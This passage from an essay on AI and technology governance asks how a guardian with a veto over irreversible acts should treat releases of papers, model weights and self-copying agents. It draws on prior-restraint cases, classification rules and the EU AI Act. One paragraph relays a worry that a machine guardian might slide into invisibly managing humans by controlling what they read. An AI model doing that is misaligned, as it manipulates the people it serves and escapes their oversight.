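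The release removes the option of a world in which nobody can use the method. No individual holds this option, because it ends as soon as one other person has the method. Bostrom's paper on information hazards lists several kinds of ignorance that people maintain on purpose, including those that protect trade secrets, the anonymity of voters and the impartiality of juries. A juror who reads about the defendant's past learns something, but the court loses the option of trying the case before people who have not read about it. The court can restore that option by replacing the juror. If the story is on every front page in the country, there is nobody to replace the juror with, even though no reader has done anything wrong.

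People value options they may never use. Sunstein notes that many would pay to keep the chance of visiting an unspoiled place, even if they are unsure they will ever go, and that American law requires officials to count this value when they assess damage to natural resources. The wish that nobody be able to make a certain weapon is at least as real as the wish that a distant island stay wild.

Counting society's options could still miss a loss, because a release could add one option and remove another, leaving the total unchanged. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point about empowerment, a measure of how many states a machine can reliably reach. If a robot replaces a dish of sushi with a vase, its empowerment may stay the same although the sushi is gone.

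Whether the collective option existed depends on who else could have ended it. If 20 laboratories have the method and any of them may publish, nobody can ensure that outsiders never learn it. A guardian that can bind all 20 gives people that option. The same paper may therefore remove something valuable in a world with a guardian but almost nothing in a world without one. Its author could fairly complain that the guardian created the option it accuses her of destroying. But agreements often create options in this way. Countries that sign a treaty against an arms race gain safety that none of them had alone, and one country can then take it away by cheating.

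The option-value test also assumes that people learn by waiting. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the usual reason for delay can disappear when only the irreversible act produces the information. His example is the release of genetically modified organisms. Open models may be partly similar, because testers can attack a model for months without learning what strangers will do with it.

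Suppose ten similar models are awaiting a decision on release. There is an equal chance that all of them will turn out well, each bringing a gain of 4, or that all will turn out badly, each bringing a loss of 5. Only a release shows which. Releasing one model and stopping there is worth ½ × 4 − ½ × 5 = −0.5. If it goes well, though, releasing the other nine adds 36, so releasing one and then deciding about the rest is worth −0.5 + ½ × 36 = 17.5. Waiting is worth 0. If a bad release brings a loss of 50 instead of 5, the same plan is worth −23 + 18 = −5, so it is better not to release any. An irreversible release can therefore pass an option-value test, depending on how bad the bad case is.

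### Eight acts under four tests

The table below applies each test to eight acts. "Yes" means the act is irreversible under that test. The table assumes that people can remove the dam and no city depends on it, that the constitution forbids its own amendment, and that the company hosting a model keeps the weights secure. It also assumes that the self-copying agent is new to outsiders and copies itself faster than people can remove it.

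| Act | Physical | Institutional | Informational | Self-propagating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a dam | No | No | No | No |
| Driving a species extinct | Yes | No | No | No |
| Adopting an entrenched constitution | No | Yes | No | No |
| Publishing a pathogen paper | No | No | Yes | No |
| Publishing a weights file | No | No | Yes | No |
| Offering a hosted model | No | No | Only for answers already given | No |
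| Releasing a self-copying agent | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publishing an ordinary news story | No | No | Yes | No |

Several entries depend on the details. The dam is physically irreversible if it wipes out the fish. An agent built on weights that are already public reveals much less to outsiders than a new one would, though it can spread just as fast. A small local newspaper with 50 known subscribers might be able to recall a story on the day it appeared.

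A guardian using only the first two columns could not tell the paper, the file or the agent from a dam that a demolition crew can remove. This is good evidence that the older tests give the wrong result for releases. But the pathogen paper and the news story have identical rows, so no test in the table distinguishes them.

### Why a lower threshold does not help

A threshold can separate two acts only if they score differently on the test. As physical objects, the pathogen paper and the news story are each a few pages of text on a server. If the guardian lowers its physical threshold far enough to catch the paper, it also catches the story, and the dam too, since removing a dam takes far more work than deleting a page. The institutional test doesn't separate the paper from the story either, because parliament could repeal the permission to print either one. Since the two acts score the same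 on both tests, combining the scores doesn't help.

Treating irreversibility as a matter of degree does not avoid the problem. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests considering how far an act's influence would persist if the people responsible came to regret it. One of its examples is making an issue well known to politicians. This refinement is useful for a political campaign because attention can fade. But by this measure, a specialist paper on a pathogen may count as less irreversible than news of a celebrity's divorce, because far more people will remember the divorce.

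The third step of the argument holds, but the fourth follows less neatly than it seems to. The informational test also gives the same result for the paper and the story. If anything, the story is harder to take back, because more people have copies. A guardian does need something extra in its rule to notice releases at all, but it needs something further to decide which ones to stop.

### One definition for everything

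A critic could accept that the older tests fail and still prefer one general definition to a list of kinds. In one possible version, an act would be irreversible if it removed a collective option that people could not regain at acceptable cost. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defends a similar general definition. He defines reversibility as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". It comes in degrees, from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. The degree depends on how long the effects last, how much it costs to revoke them and whether something else can replace what was lost. Buhr and colleagues quote a similar, older maxim from the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston, that people should not disturb an ecosystem in a way they could not put right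 if they later wished to.

A general definition covers the fish, the constitution, the paper and the agent in one sentence. It would also cover kinds of acts that nobody has thought of yet. This is an advantage in a charter meant to last for centuries, because a list tempts people to devise something that isn't on it.

The general definition also takes account of defences, and on this point it is better than the informational test. In Verbruggen's account, whether one thing can substitute for another depends partly on the relative weight people give to strict identity and to function. If the point of keeping a pathogen secret was to keep people safe from it, a cheap and reliable vaccine serves the same purpose. Judged by function, the vaccine reverses the release, although every copy of the paper survives. The informational test would still class the release as irreversible, which is correct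 about the knowledge but no longer matters much.

Its weakness is that "collective option" and "acceptable cost" are hard to define. A newspaper that reveals a minister's bribe ends the option of nobody knowing about it, and the minister would very much want that option back. What counts as an acceptable cost can also change. Buhr and colleagues quote two ecologists who say that reversibility often depends on costs and public support. By that standard, an act could become irreversible because voters had lost interest in undoing it. The drafters would have to specify which options count and what cost is acceptable to restore them. For releases, they would probably have to address copies and recall, and so include the separate test as a sub-clause.

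### One class of release or two

If releases get a separate test, a single one could cover anything whose copies escape control. The best argument for a single test is that a paper and a replicator differ only in what does the copying. Readers forward a paper and cells multiply a virus, but in both cases the danger comes from copies that nobody controls, and their number grows if each copy leads to more than one other. Real releases also mix the two kinds of copying. A malicious program may spread only when somebody clicks on a link, so people do part of the copying. An AI agent can carry a weights file and leave inert copies on the machines it visits. A guardian with two tests would have to decide which one applied in such cases, and a developer would argue for the more lenient.

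The opposite view is that there should be two tests, because undoing each kind of release takes different work. The campaign that ended the spread of smallpox could not have removed the virus's published genome from the world's computers. On this view, the guardian needs to know before a file is released how many people will have it and how determined they will be to keep it, whereas before a replicator is released it needs to know how fast copies appear and how fast people can remove them.

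The answers can differ, as a threshold gene drive shows. The design is permanently public once a journal prints it, but people can remove the altered animals by releasing enough unmodified ones. With two tests, the guardian could treat the animals as recoverable and the design as irreversible. With a single test that depended only on whether copies had escaped their maker's control, it would have to treat both as irreversible.

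Mistaken vetoes on papers and on replicators do different kinds of harm, which is a stronger reason for two tests than the difference in how the two spread. A blocked paper may contain arguments that the reflection needs. Releasing a worm adds no argument about what is valuable, so the guardian could accept stopping some harmless worms by mistake. Two tests therefore allow a lower bar for vetoing replicators than for vetoing papers. The lower bar could still do harm, because a mistaken veto on a gene drive against malaria could lead to many deaths.

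### Severity instead

The most radical proposal is to drop irreversibility as a criterion and use severity alone. Sunstein sets out much of the case for this, although he does not ultimately accept it. He argues that if an effect is irreversible when restoration is impossible or extremely difficult, then irreversibility is one aspect of how serious the effect is, and so only "a kind of amplifier". For example, air pollution that would kill 200 people a year does more serious harm than pollution that would make 200 people ill, and that judgement already reflects the fact that death cannot be reversed.

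The argument is persuasive for releases, because severity distinguishes the pathogen paper from the news story. Accepting it would also let the guardian act against a dangerous hosted model. If such a model helped thousands of people make weapons before anyone noticed, switching it off would not undo the deaths those weapons had already caused.

Sunstein's observation that there may be irreversible losses on every side supports the same conclusion. A country that cuts its use of fossil fuels may build more nuclear plants, which could also cause irreversible harm. Similarly, a guardian that blocks a paper on a dangerous virus may leave doctors unprepared for a natural outbreak. When allowing the paper and blocking it could each lead to deaths, the guardian cannot decide on irreversibility alone and has to consider how large and how likely the losses are.

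Sunstein nonetheless concludes that irreversibility has a distinct role in its economic sense, as a reason to pay for flexibility while people learn. His earlier article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposed one precautionary principle for irreversible harms, based on this economic reasoning, and another for catastrophes. Under the second, regulators should take special precautions against the worst case, partly because people fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses.

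Severity works badly as the only test because the guardian has to apply it before the act, when severity is hard to judge. In 1939 Szilard feared that fission would soon lead to a bomb, while Joliot, who knew much the same physics, thought a bomb was many years away. Both would have agreed that nobody could recall an issue of the *Physical Review* once subscribers had it. A guardian can often use a distribution list to judge whether a release can be recalled. A severity test would also let the guardian veto ruinous taxes and badly planned wars, so the veto would lose the narrow scope that made it attractive.

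These objections are much weaker if severity is a second condition that applies only after the guardian has shown that a release could not be recalled. The guardian could then stop the pathogen paper but would have to leave the news story alone. It would still miss the hosted model and have to judge which harms are severe enough. But that judgement is smaller than the one left to the reflection, since people who disagree about what a good future would contain can mostly agree on preventing a man-made plague.

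## What a veto over information would cost the reflection

A guardian that blocks a paper may also block part of the debate over whether it should have done so, whereas people can still debate its decision to stop a spaceship. The power to block releases is the most dangerous part of a guardian's veto because whoever decides what people may read can influence what they conclude is valuable.

A slight bias in what a guardian blocks can decide the result of a reflection, and it becomes more likely to do so the longer the reflection lasts. Suppose people are choosing between two views of what matters and adopt the one with more published arguments on its side. Each new argument is equally likely to favour either view. If the guardian wrongly blocks a tenth of the arguments for the second view and none for the first, the first has about a 70% chance of winning after 100 arguments. After 1,000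 the chance is about 95%, and after 10,000 the second view is almost certain to lose. Blocking a tenth of the arguments for both views would leave the chances even.

Real arguments vary in importance, and readers could correct for the guardian's bias if they knew what it was. But a guardian can be biased without meaning to be. This is especially likely with criticism of the guardian itself, since anyone who wants to show that it blocks harmless findings has to describe some of them.

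### Mill on fallible censors

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that an opinion censors want to suppress may be true. However sure they feel that it is false, they have no right to decide the question for everyone else and take away the means of judging it. "All silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility," he wrote. He thought suppressing an opinion would be wrong even if people could be certain it was false.

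A defender of the guardian can reply that a virus's genetic sequence is not an opinion, and that nobody settles a moral question by reading one. Even Mill, who thought newspapers should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, accepted that the state could punish someone for saying so to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house. Blocking only working instructions for a weapon would arguably be closer to that restriction than to censoring philosophy.

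This reply protects most moral argument. But the guardian's belief that a particular paper is dangerous is also an opinion, and it may be wrong. Mill accepted that people must act on uncertain beliefs, but he thought they were justified in doing so only while others were free to contradict those beliefs. A veto on the paper withholds the evidence others would need to contradict the guardian.

Some moral arguments could also count as hazards. An argument that persuaded most people to end the reflection early, or to let humanity die out, would be as hard to retract as any dangerous recipe. A guardian appointed to protect the reflection might sincerely want to block such an argument, even though the reflection exists to consider arguments of this kind.

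If the guardian is a machine, its designers could try to make it less sure of itself. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Humble Superintelligence*, proposes an AI that takes seriously the chance that less capable people are right, tries small steps before large ones and seeks others' approval before it acts. Holding a dangerous paper back briefly is a small step, but letting it appear is not. However, the machine could not seek informed approval for a veto without showing people what it wanted to withhold. A commenter on the proposal worried that a machine that saw itself as leaving humans alone, as a nature lover leaves wild animals alone, might slide into managing them invisibly, which would be easy if it controlled what they read.

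### The hydrogen bomb article

American courts presume that a prior restraint, an official order that stops publication in advance, is unconstitutional. One of the few exceptions is *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), a ruling of the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. The freelance writer Howard Morland had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, about how a hydrogen bomb works. He said everything in it came from unclassified sources. In February 1979 the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that a significant portion was secret and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and on 9 March the court temporarily stopped publication.

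Later that month Judge Robert Warren extended the order until the case was over. He did not think the article would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he found that it contained vital ideas about the weapon that he could not find in public sources, and that these might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He saw no plausible reason the public needed such details to debate nuclear policy.

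The magazine's editor wanted to show that official secrecy was ineffective, and his evidence was an article that a freelance writer had assembled from public sources. Without the technical parts, readers would have had to take his word for it. A guardian would often face this difficulty, because the details that make a release dangerous may also prove a political point.

One way to protect political debate is to limit the veto to a few narrow subjects. American law had already done that here, because the ban applied only to "restricted data" under the Atomic Energy Act. But the Act defines restricted data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material for them, and the use of that material to generate energy, unless officials have released it. On paper, these three subjects covered much of the civilian power industry and the work of a writer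 who had never held a secret document. Tighter wording would help, but it would not separate dangerous information from politically important information. The Federation of American Scientists told the court that research on recombinant DNA, then a new technique for combining genes, might someday reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish while raising questions that the public badly needed to discuss.

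Outside review did not settle the matter either. Warren read statements from distinguished scientists on both sides and concluded that wise and patriotic people could hold "diametrically opposite opinions". He declined to appoint expert advisers because he expected them only to add to the disagreement. A court can usefully make a guardian give evidence and answer questions, but judges who cannot assess the physics may end up choosing which expert to believe.

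The government gave up its case after newspapers printed two letters about the secret, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an entry in a university encyclopaedia on free speech. In the first, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory pointed a senator to published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Then a private citizen, Charles Hansen, set out the secret in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper printed that too. The Seventh Circuit appeals court dismissed the case on 1 October, and the article appeared in November.

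The order had delayed publication by about eight months. The article may still have been harmful, because collecting scattered facts in one place can help a reader who would not have found them alone. But people learned how weak the secret was only because newspapers printed a letter that officials had classified. A guardian with firm control over releases would have blocked the letter for the same reason as the article, and nobody outside would have discovered that the veto was pointless.

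### Vetoes without reasons

When the magazine asked Warren to lift his order, he answered in a secret opinion that the magazine was not allowed to read, so the editors could not correct any mistakes in his reasoning. A guardian would have the same problem with many of its vetoes, because a full explanation of why a paper is dangerous may reveal most of what makes it dangerous. The paper's author may not know which paragraph caused the veto, and everyone else would not know what the paper contains either.

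Officials also withhold reasons when no such necessity is obvious. CounterPunch's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech* (2026) notes that the order shutting off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June was still secret three days later, although Anthropic had described its contents. The free-speech newsletter *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026) called the order a prior restraint, and an arbitrary one, because the government had disclosed neither the specific threat nor the law it relied on.

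That spring the White House had also refused to let Anthropic offer an earlier version of Mythos to more companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, could not tell whether officials were worried about security or wanted to punish European governments, which were seeking access for their own firms. He supports advance approval for the most powerful models if the rules are formal and hard to abuse, but thinks informal refusals prevent planning and invite corruption. A more general framework existed by October, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes it as a de facto licensing system whose text was still not public, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

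A guardian could avoid some of this secrecy by publishing its rules, how many vetoes it has issued and the subject of each. Outsiders might then notice bias, for instance if most of the blocked papers criticised the guardian. But they still could not tell whether those papers had been dangerous.

Critics with security clearances could review the vetoes. Warren proposed something similar before he issued his order. His panel of two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge, all with clearances, would have spent ten days looking for a compromise over the disputed passages. The parties did not accept the proposal. A standing panel of this kind could tell the public that a veto was wrong without saying exactly why. But its members would have to be independent, and a guardian that controlled security clearances could keep its most effective opponents off the panel.

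Adding critics raises the chance of finding a mistake but also the chance of a leak. If each has an independent 1% chance of revealing the secret, the chance that at least one does is about 5% with five critics and 39% with 50. The public would also have to decide whom to believe when the panel disagreed with the guardian, since neither side could show its evidence.

### Reading every manuscript

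The government could act against *The Progressive* only because the magazine had sent it the article. A guardian could not count on being sent work in advance, so to stop a release in time it would have to read everything before publication. It might want to read private messages too, since an email to a few hundred strangers is also a release. People who know that an official will see their drafts may avoid unpopular ideas long before the official objects to anything.

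The more papers the guardian reads, the more harmless ones it also wrongly blocks. Suppose researchers write a million papers a year, ten of them truly dangerous, and the guardian catches every dangerous paper it reads but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would block about 10,000 harmless papers to stop ten dangerous ones. If it read only a few subjects, with 10,000 papers that included eight of the ten, it would wrongly block about 100 and miss two dangerous ones. Reading fewer subjects reduces both the surveillance and the wrongful blocks, but the guardian would still need some way to notice authors who described their work as belonging to another subject.

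### Whether suppression can be undone

The argument for a narrow veto assumes that people can later correct a wrongful veto but not a wrongful release. The US Supreme Court cast doubt on the first half of this assumption in *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976). After police arrested a man for murdering six members of a family in a small Nebraska town, state judges forbade the press to report his confession until the court had chosen a jury. The order even barred the press from reporting its exact terms. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled the order unconstitutional.

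Chief Justice Burger wrote that a prior restraint has an "immediate and irreversible sanction", whereas punishment after publication normally takes full effect only when the appeals are over. The threat of punishment "chills" speech, he wrote, but a prior restraint "freezes" it, at least for a time. He accepted that the Nebraska order only postponed the news. It had expired in January 1976, less than three months after the first order in the case, but nobody could give back the time during which people would have read the reports.

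Warren took the opposite view three years later. He wrote that people can overthrow a dictator who censors the press, repeal a bad law or correct a judge's error, but they cannot correct a mistake that costs lives. He called this the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the magazine from publishing would seriously infringe its rights, but wrongly allowing it to publish might help to bring about a nuclear war.

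The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, reasoned similarly in a case about computer files for 3D-printing guns. Defense Distributed wanted to put the files online while it challenged the State Department's export rules. In an opinion by Judge Davis (2016), the court refused. Techdirt quotes the reasoning that the files "would never go away", so even temporary permission would harm national security forever, while the harm to free speech might be only temporary. Reason objected that this argument depended heavily on the word "might". A dissent criticized the court for relying on a mere assertion of a security interest without asking whether the company was likely to win.

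The comparison between permanent and temporary harm can't justify a veto by itself, because it would favour suppressing even a cookery book.

Whether suppression is reversible depends on what happens before it ends. The guardian can easily restore a blocked text if it keeps a sealed copy of everything it stops, with the date and the author's name. In a reflection that lasts 1,000 years, a ten-year delay to one argument may then matter little, but it matters a great deal if people take an irreversible decision during those years that the argument would have changed. The guardian could reduce this risk by postponing such decisions while it withholds a relevant argument, provided that it recognised which arguments were relevant. People may also leave papers unwritten because they expect a veto, and the guardian would have no copy of those to restore.

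Warren's examples of correction have a further weakness. People overthrow dictators and repeal bad laws partly because they find out what those dictators and laws have done. A guardian that can hide its own mistakes makes such correction less likely, so whether its vetoes can be reversed depends on a free press in every area outside its reach.

### Model weights as speech

Most people download a weights file to run it, and nobody reads the numbers for their argument, so it is disputed whether publishing weights counts as speech under the US First Amendment. CounterPunch argues that it does, because courts have held that code is speech and AI models are code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, rejects the comparison, arguing that people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights mainly give instructions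 to machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

Others start from what a model produces. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies on Americans' right to receive ideas from any source and on developers' right to make editorial choices, such as which training data to use. An essay in Lawfare treats language models as a form of "pure speech". Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a chatbot may give an opinion about the best Beatle that nobody at the company holds, which makes it hard to see the opinion as one person communicating with another. The reply still allows that some laws about weights could be unconstitutional.

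American law would not bind a guardian of the whole world, but the dispute still matters to it because people may do much of their reflecting with the help of AI. Blocking a model could then deprive them of arguments, and if only hosted models remained, the companies that owned them would decide what users could discuss with them. The loss is still usually smaller than when a guardian blocks a paper, because a user can often get a similar argument from another model, while a suppressed paper may contain an argument that exists nowhere else.

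Uncertainty about whether model weights are speech need not prevent regulation. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections despite this uncertainty. This seems the safer choice, because the protections would add some delay and paperwork if weights turn out not to be speech, while a system without them would have censored people for years if they are.

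*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, gives some idea of what strong protections look like. The Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the censor and required a prompt court decision, with only a brief restraint in the meantime. A guardian could accept the same duties, but they would be harder to fulfil for model weights. A judge can watch a film in an afternoon, while auditors may need months to find out what a model can do. A strict deadline might force the court to decide on poor evidence, but without one a temporary restraint could last as long as the audit.

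### Holds that grow longer

An expiry date may not keep control temporary, because short periods of control can grow into long ones. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can at first secure their power for only ten years. They use those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure 40 more. Control can become permanent this way even if nobody planned it, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Control can also deepen, as when a group first keeps itself in office and only later locks in particular laws or values.

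Renewable holds could follow the same course. If a one-year hold has an independent 90% chance of being renewed each year, it has about a 1% chance of surviving 44 renewals and will almost certainly end some day. But if each renewal halves the chance that the next one fails, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, there is an 81% chance that the hold never ends. Renewals could well get easier like this. Researchers who cannot publish move to other subjects, and after a few decades nobody outside the guardian's office may understand the blocked work well enough to argue for its release. Officials may also find it easier to repeat last year's reasons than to admit they were wrong.

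MacAskill thinks the same dynamic can work for good. A society that was not wise enough to choose a long reflection at the start might reach one by repeatedly choosing to think a little longer. For example, a country that leads in AI might pause development for one month, which is much easier to achieve than a pause of decades. By the end of the month, its leaders might see that they need another, and later several more. They would make each decision with the latest information and better AI advice. Similarly, he suggests that a global convention with a month to write a constitution could adopt a temporary one for a year while it continued its work.

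One commenter on this idea warned that opponents would treat a one-month pause as the start of an indefinite one, which would make it harder to win support. Another pointed out that the rulers in the first story want the same thing throughout, whereas the second story depends on people changing their minds as they deliberate, and it is less clear why that would lead to ever longer pauses. This commenter also thought that a series of temporary constitutions, each lasting longer than the one before, might itself be a gradual lock-in.

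During a pause in AI development, the public can study the question and change its mind about whether to continue. But a hold on a paper prevents most people from studying it, so they know no more about the danger at the tenth renewal than at the first. Such holds are therefore more like MacAskill's first story than his second, unless cleared critics can examine the paper and defenders use the time to prepare.

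Expiry can also hinder outside review. The Nebraska order had ended before the Supreme Court ruled on it, but the Court took the case anyway because such orders are usually too short-lived for a full review. A guardian could avoid review by letting each hold lapse just before a court reached it and then imposing a new one. A charter could allow courts to judge holds that had already ended, as the Supreme Court did, but the ruling would come too late for the author whose work was held first.

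An expiry date has the opposite fault when the guardian is right to withhold something. The formula for a deadly virus may be as dangerous in 500 years as it is today, and a single failed renewal would allow its publication. Even with a 99% chance of success each time, a hold would have only a 37% chance of surviving 100 renewals.

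## Tests that a veto clause could use

Several existing laws include tests of whether disclosed information can be retrieved or how far a released organism will spread. Drafters of a veto clause could borrow the wording of these tests and learn from its faults, although legislators did not write them for a guardian.

### Whether anyone can get it back

*Executive Order 13526* (2009) governs most official secrets in the US. Under the order, an agency that has declassified a document and put it in a public archive may classify it again only if "the information may be reasonably recovered without bringing undue attention to the information". The agency's head must also find, document by document, that this is necessary to prevent significant and demonstrable damage to national security. In July 2026 the detailed rules still cited the order as their authority.

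Those rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010), require officials to check that "most individual recipients or holders are known and can be contacted" and that the information will not spread more widely. If it has been online, officials consider how many times people accessed it, in what form, and whether anyone copied or publicised it.

Officials who find that a published document is beyond recovery have to leave it public. A guardian would ask before publication whether a release would be beyond recovery, and could step in if so. The online criteria adapt easily to this use because they already consider the form of access, which separates a hosted model from a public download.

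A recoverability test stops a guardian from blocking disclosures that somebody could retrieve, such as a manuscript sent to six reviewers. Requiring only that most copies be recoverable is too weak, since one surviving copy is enough to undo a recall. A developer could also exploit a test based on known recipients by sending weights to 500 registered customers. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak would be over 99%. The test should therefore cover every copy, including those that recipients are likely to make.

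Trade-secret law adds a distinction between using something and releasing it. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit wrote in 1984 that "a trade secret once lost is, of course, lost forever," and courts often presumed from this that disclosure causes irreparable harm. In 2009 the same court narrowed the presumption in a dispute over train brakes. Money can often compensate the owner if a rival uses a stolen secret but keeps it from everyone else, so the presumption fits better when the rival is likely to spread the secret. By the same reasoning, a company that runs a dangerous model on its own servers has not released it, though it may do great harm.

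### Recall under the EU AI Act

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" where this is necessary and appropriate. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calls these the most extreme measures available and gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could use them. A provider that deliberately or negligently ignores the request risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

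The Commission may order a provider to recall a model, but *Article 3* of the Act defines recall only for AI systems. Recalling a system means "any measure aiming to achieve the return to the provider", or aiming to take the system out of service or disable it. If courts apply the same definition to models, a developer whose weights are already on thousands of disks could take down the download page, ask other websites to delete their copies and write to its customers. Because the definition depends on the aim of a measure and not its result, the developer might comply fully while most of the copies stayed in use.

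The definition also concerns systems made available to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, such as someone running the model at home. An order would probably still stop companies in Europe from offering the model to customers. Only a restriction before the upload would keep the file from everyone else, and the Commission probably could not impose one in time, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development before they reach the market.

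A clause for a guardian should define recall by its result, so that emailing people to ask them to delete their copies isn't enough to satisfy it. This test works better as a forecast that the guardian has to make before release. It is useless as a duty afterward, because no developer can prove that the last copy is gone.

### Which releases the clause covers

The EU's Directive 2001/18 sets special rules for releasing genetically modified organisms because they may reproduce and cross borders, with effects that may be irreversible. Nobody may release such an organism without official consent. Applicants must assess the risks and explain how they would control the organism if it spread unexpectedly.

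Under the preamble, containment should also be reduced and "the scale of release increased gradually, step by step", with each new step taken only if the results of the earlier ones suggest that it is safe. The directive is still in force, although the EU has been moving to relax the rules for some gene-edited plants.

This approach works if a small release stays small, as with a trial field that a farmer can plough up. It fails for an unconfined gene drive, because even a small trial may become a full release. Developers of AI models can move in stages from internal tests to a hosted service to selected partners, and Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. But the last step, from a few partners to a public download, can't be made gradual, so a guardian should focus on that step.

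A clause that names the kinds of release it covers, such as working methods, tools and things that copy themselves, keeps the guardian from interfering with ordinary conversation. It also gives people a reason to disguise a weapon recipe as something else, and it may miss kinds of release that nobody has invented yet. Broad categories reduce these risks but give ordinary conversation much less protection. One of the eight categories in the US secrecy order, for example, is scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security.

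The order also lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new that meets the usual standards. A guardian with this power could stop someone from assembling a weapon design out of harmless pieces, but it could also veto a review article that contained only public information.

### How much harm is enough

American officials may classify information if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. They mark it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret depending on whether the expected damage is ordinary, serious or exceptionally grave. They must be able to describe the damage, but need not do so in writing unless somebody challenges the decision or demands access.

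The lowest of these thresholds excludes very little. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, Lauren Harper attributes routine secrecy to a lack of objective standards. She notes that the State Department may approve a document for release while the CIA insists on keeping it secret. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, officials made 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, which apply earlier decisions to new documents. That is about 840 derivative decisions for each original one. The figures don't show how much of this secrecy was unnecessary, and the agency that collected them stopped because the data were so poor.

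Dries Buytaert, who founded the website software Drupal, proposed a much higher threshold in his 2026 essay *Responsibility follows control*, published on his site dri.es. He favours open weights and would let a government block a model only if clear evidence supported a yes to two questions. The first is "Would releasing this model make catastrophic harm much easier?", compared with closed models and other tools already available. The second is "Would blocking its release meaningfully reduce that danger?" The answer is no if people could simply get the same thing from another country or website. He defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or something comparably systemic, which excludes fraud and ordinary abuse. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open model met the standard, but he thought one eventually would.

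Buytaert's two questions would keep a guardian from blocking releases that change little, but neither covers whether anyone could recall the model. He gives the permanence of open weights as the strongest argument for restricting them, yet his test would also allow a government to block a hosted model. A guardian limited to vetoing irreversible actions needs a separate test for whether a release can be undone.

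Comparing each model with what is already available also misses gradual change. Suppose ten open models appear one after another, and each makes a catastrophe 1.2 times easier than the one before. No single release makes it much easier, but together they make it about six times easier. Comparing each model with what was available two years earlier would catch more of this change. But blocking only the latest model gains little, so the guardian would often have to act early in the series, when the evidence was weakest.

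### Who has to prove it

Under the White House order, officials who significantly doubt that information needs classifying must leave it unclassified. If they doubt the level, they must choose the lower one. These rules are sensible for avoiding unnecessary secrecy, but they depend on the official's own doubt, and nobody can enforce them in court.

People who write about open models disagree over who should bear the burden of proof. Buytaert would put it on the government, while Özcan and colleagues would have developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. If the guardian has to prove danger, it cannot block a release on suspicion alone, but untested models will get through. Requiring developers to prove safety would keep untested models closed, including harmless ones whose makers can't afford the tests. Authors would find safety even harder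 to prove, because nobody can show that a paper will never help a murderer.

A government that bears the burden of proof also needs access to the evidence. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a process for testing the cyber abilities of advanced models, but developers take part voluntarily. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the order forbids officials to treat the process as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer that expected bad results could therefore decline to take part. A veto clause could require developers to let the guardian test a model without requiring them to prove it safe.

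The amount of proof can depend on what the guardian wants to do. If blocking a dangerous release averts a harm of H, and blocking a harmless one costs C, a veto is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above

C / (C + H)

Suppose a six-month hold would do 10 units of harm if the release were harmless and prevent 100 if it were dangerous. The guardian should then act if the chance of danger is above 9%. If a permanent bar would do 500 units of harm and prevent 1,000, the chance would have to be above 33%. This supports requiring less proof for the first hold than for later renewals, when the total harm from the delay has grown. The risk is that a guardian with weak evidence will always begin with a hold because holds are so easy to get.

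### How long a hold should last

American courts have used both permanent and temporary injunctions to protect trade secrets. In 1936 the Seventh Circuit appeals court upheld a permanent injunction against a company that had misused a secret process, even though a patent had since made the process public. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, rejects that approach. Under the Act, an injunction ends when the secret no longer exists, although a judge may extend it for a reasonable time "in order to eliminate commercial advantage that otherwise would be derived from the misappropriation".

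One test limits an injunction to the length of the head start the wrongdoer gained. In a 1965 case about precision tape recorders, the Ninth Circuit upheld a two-year injunction, roughly the time an honest competitor would have needed to build a similar machine. The court thought a permanent injunction would stop engineers from using their knowledge and skill.

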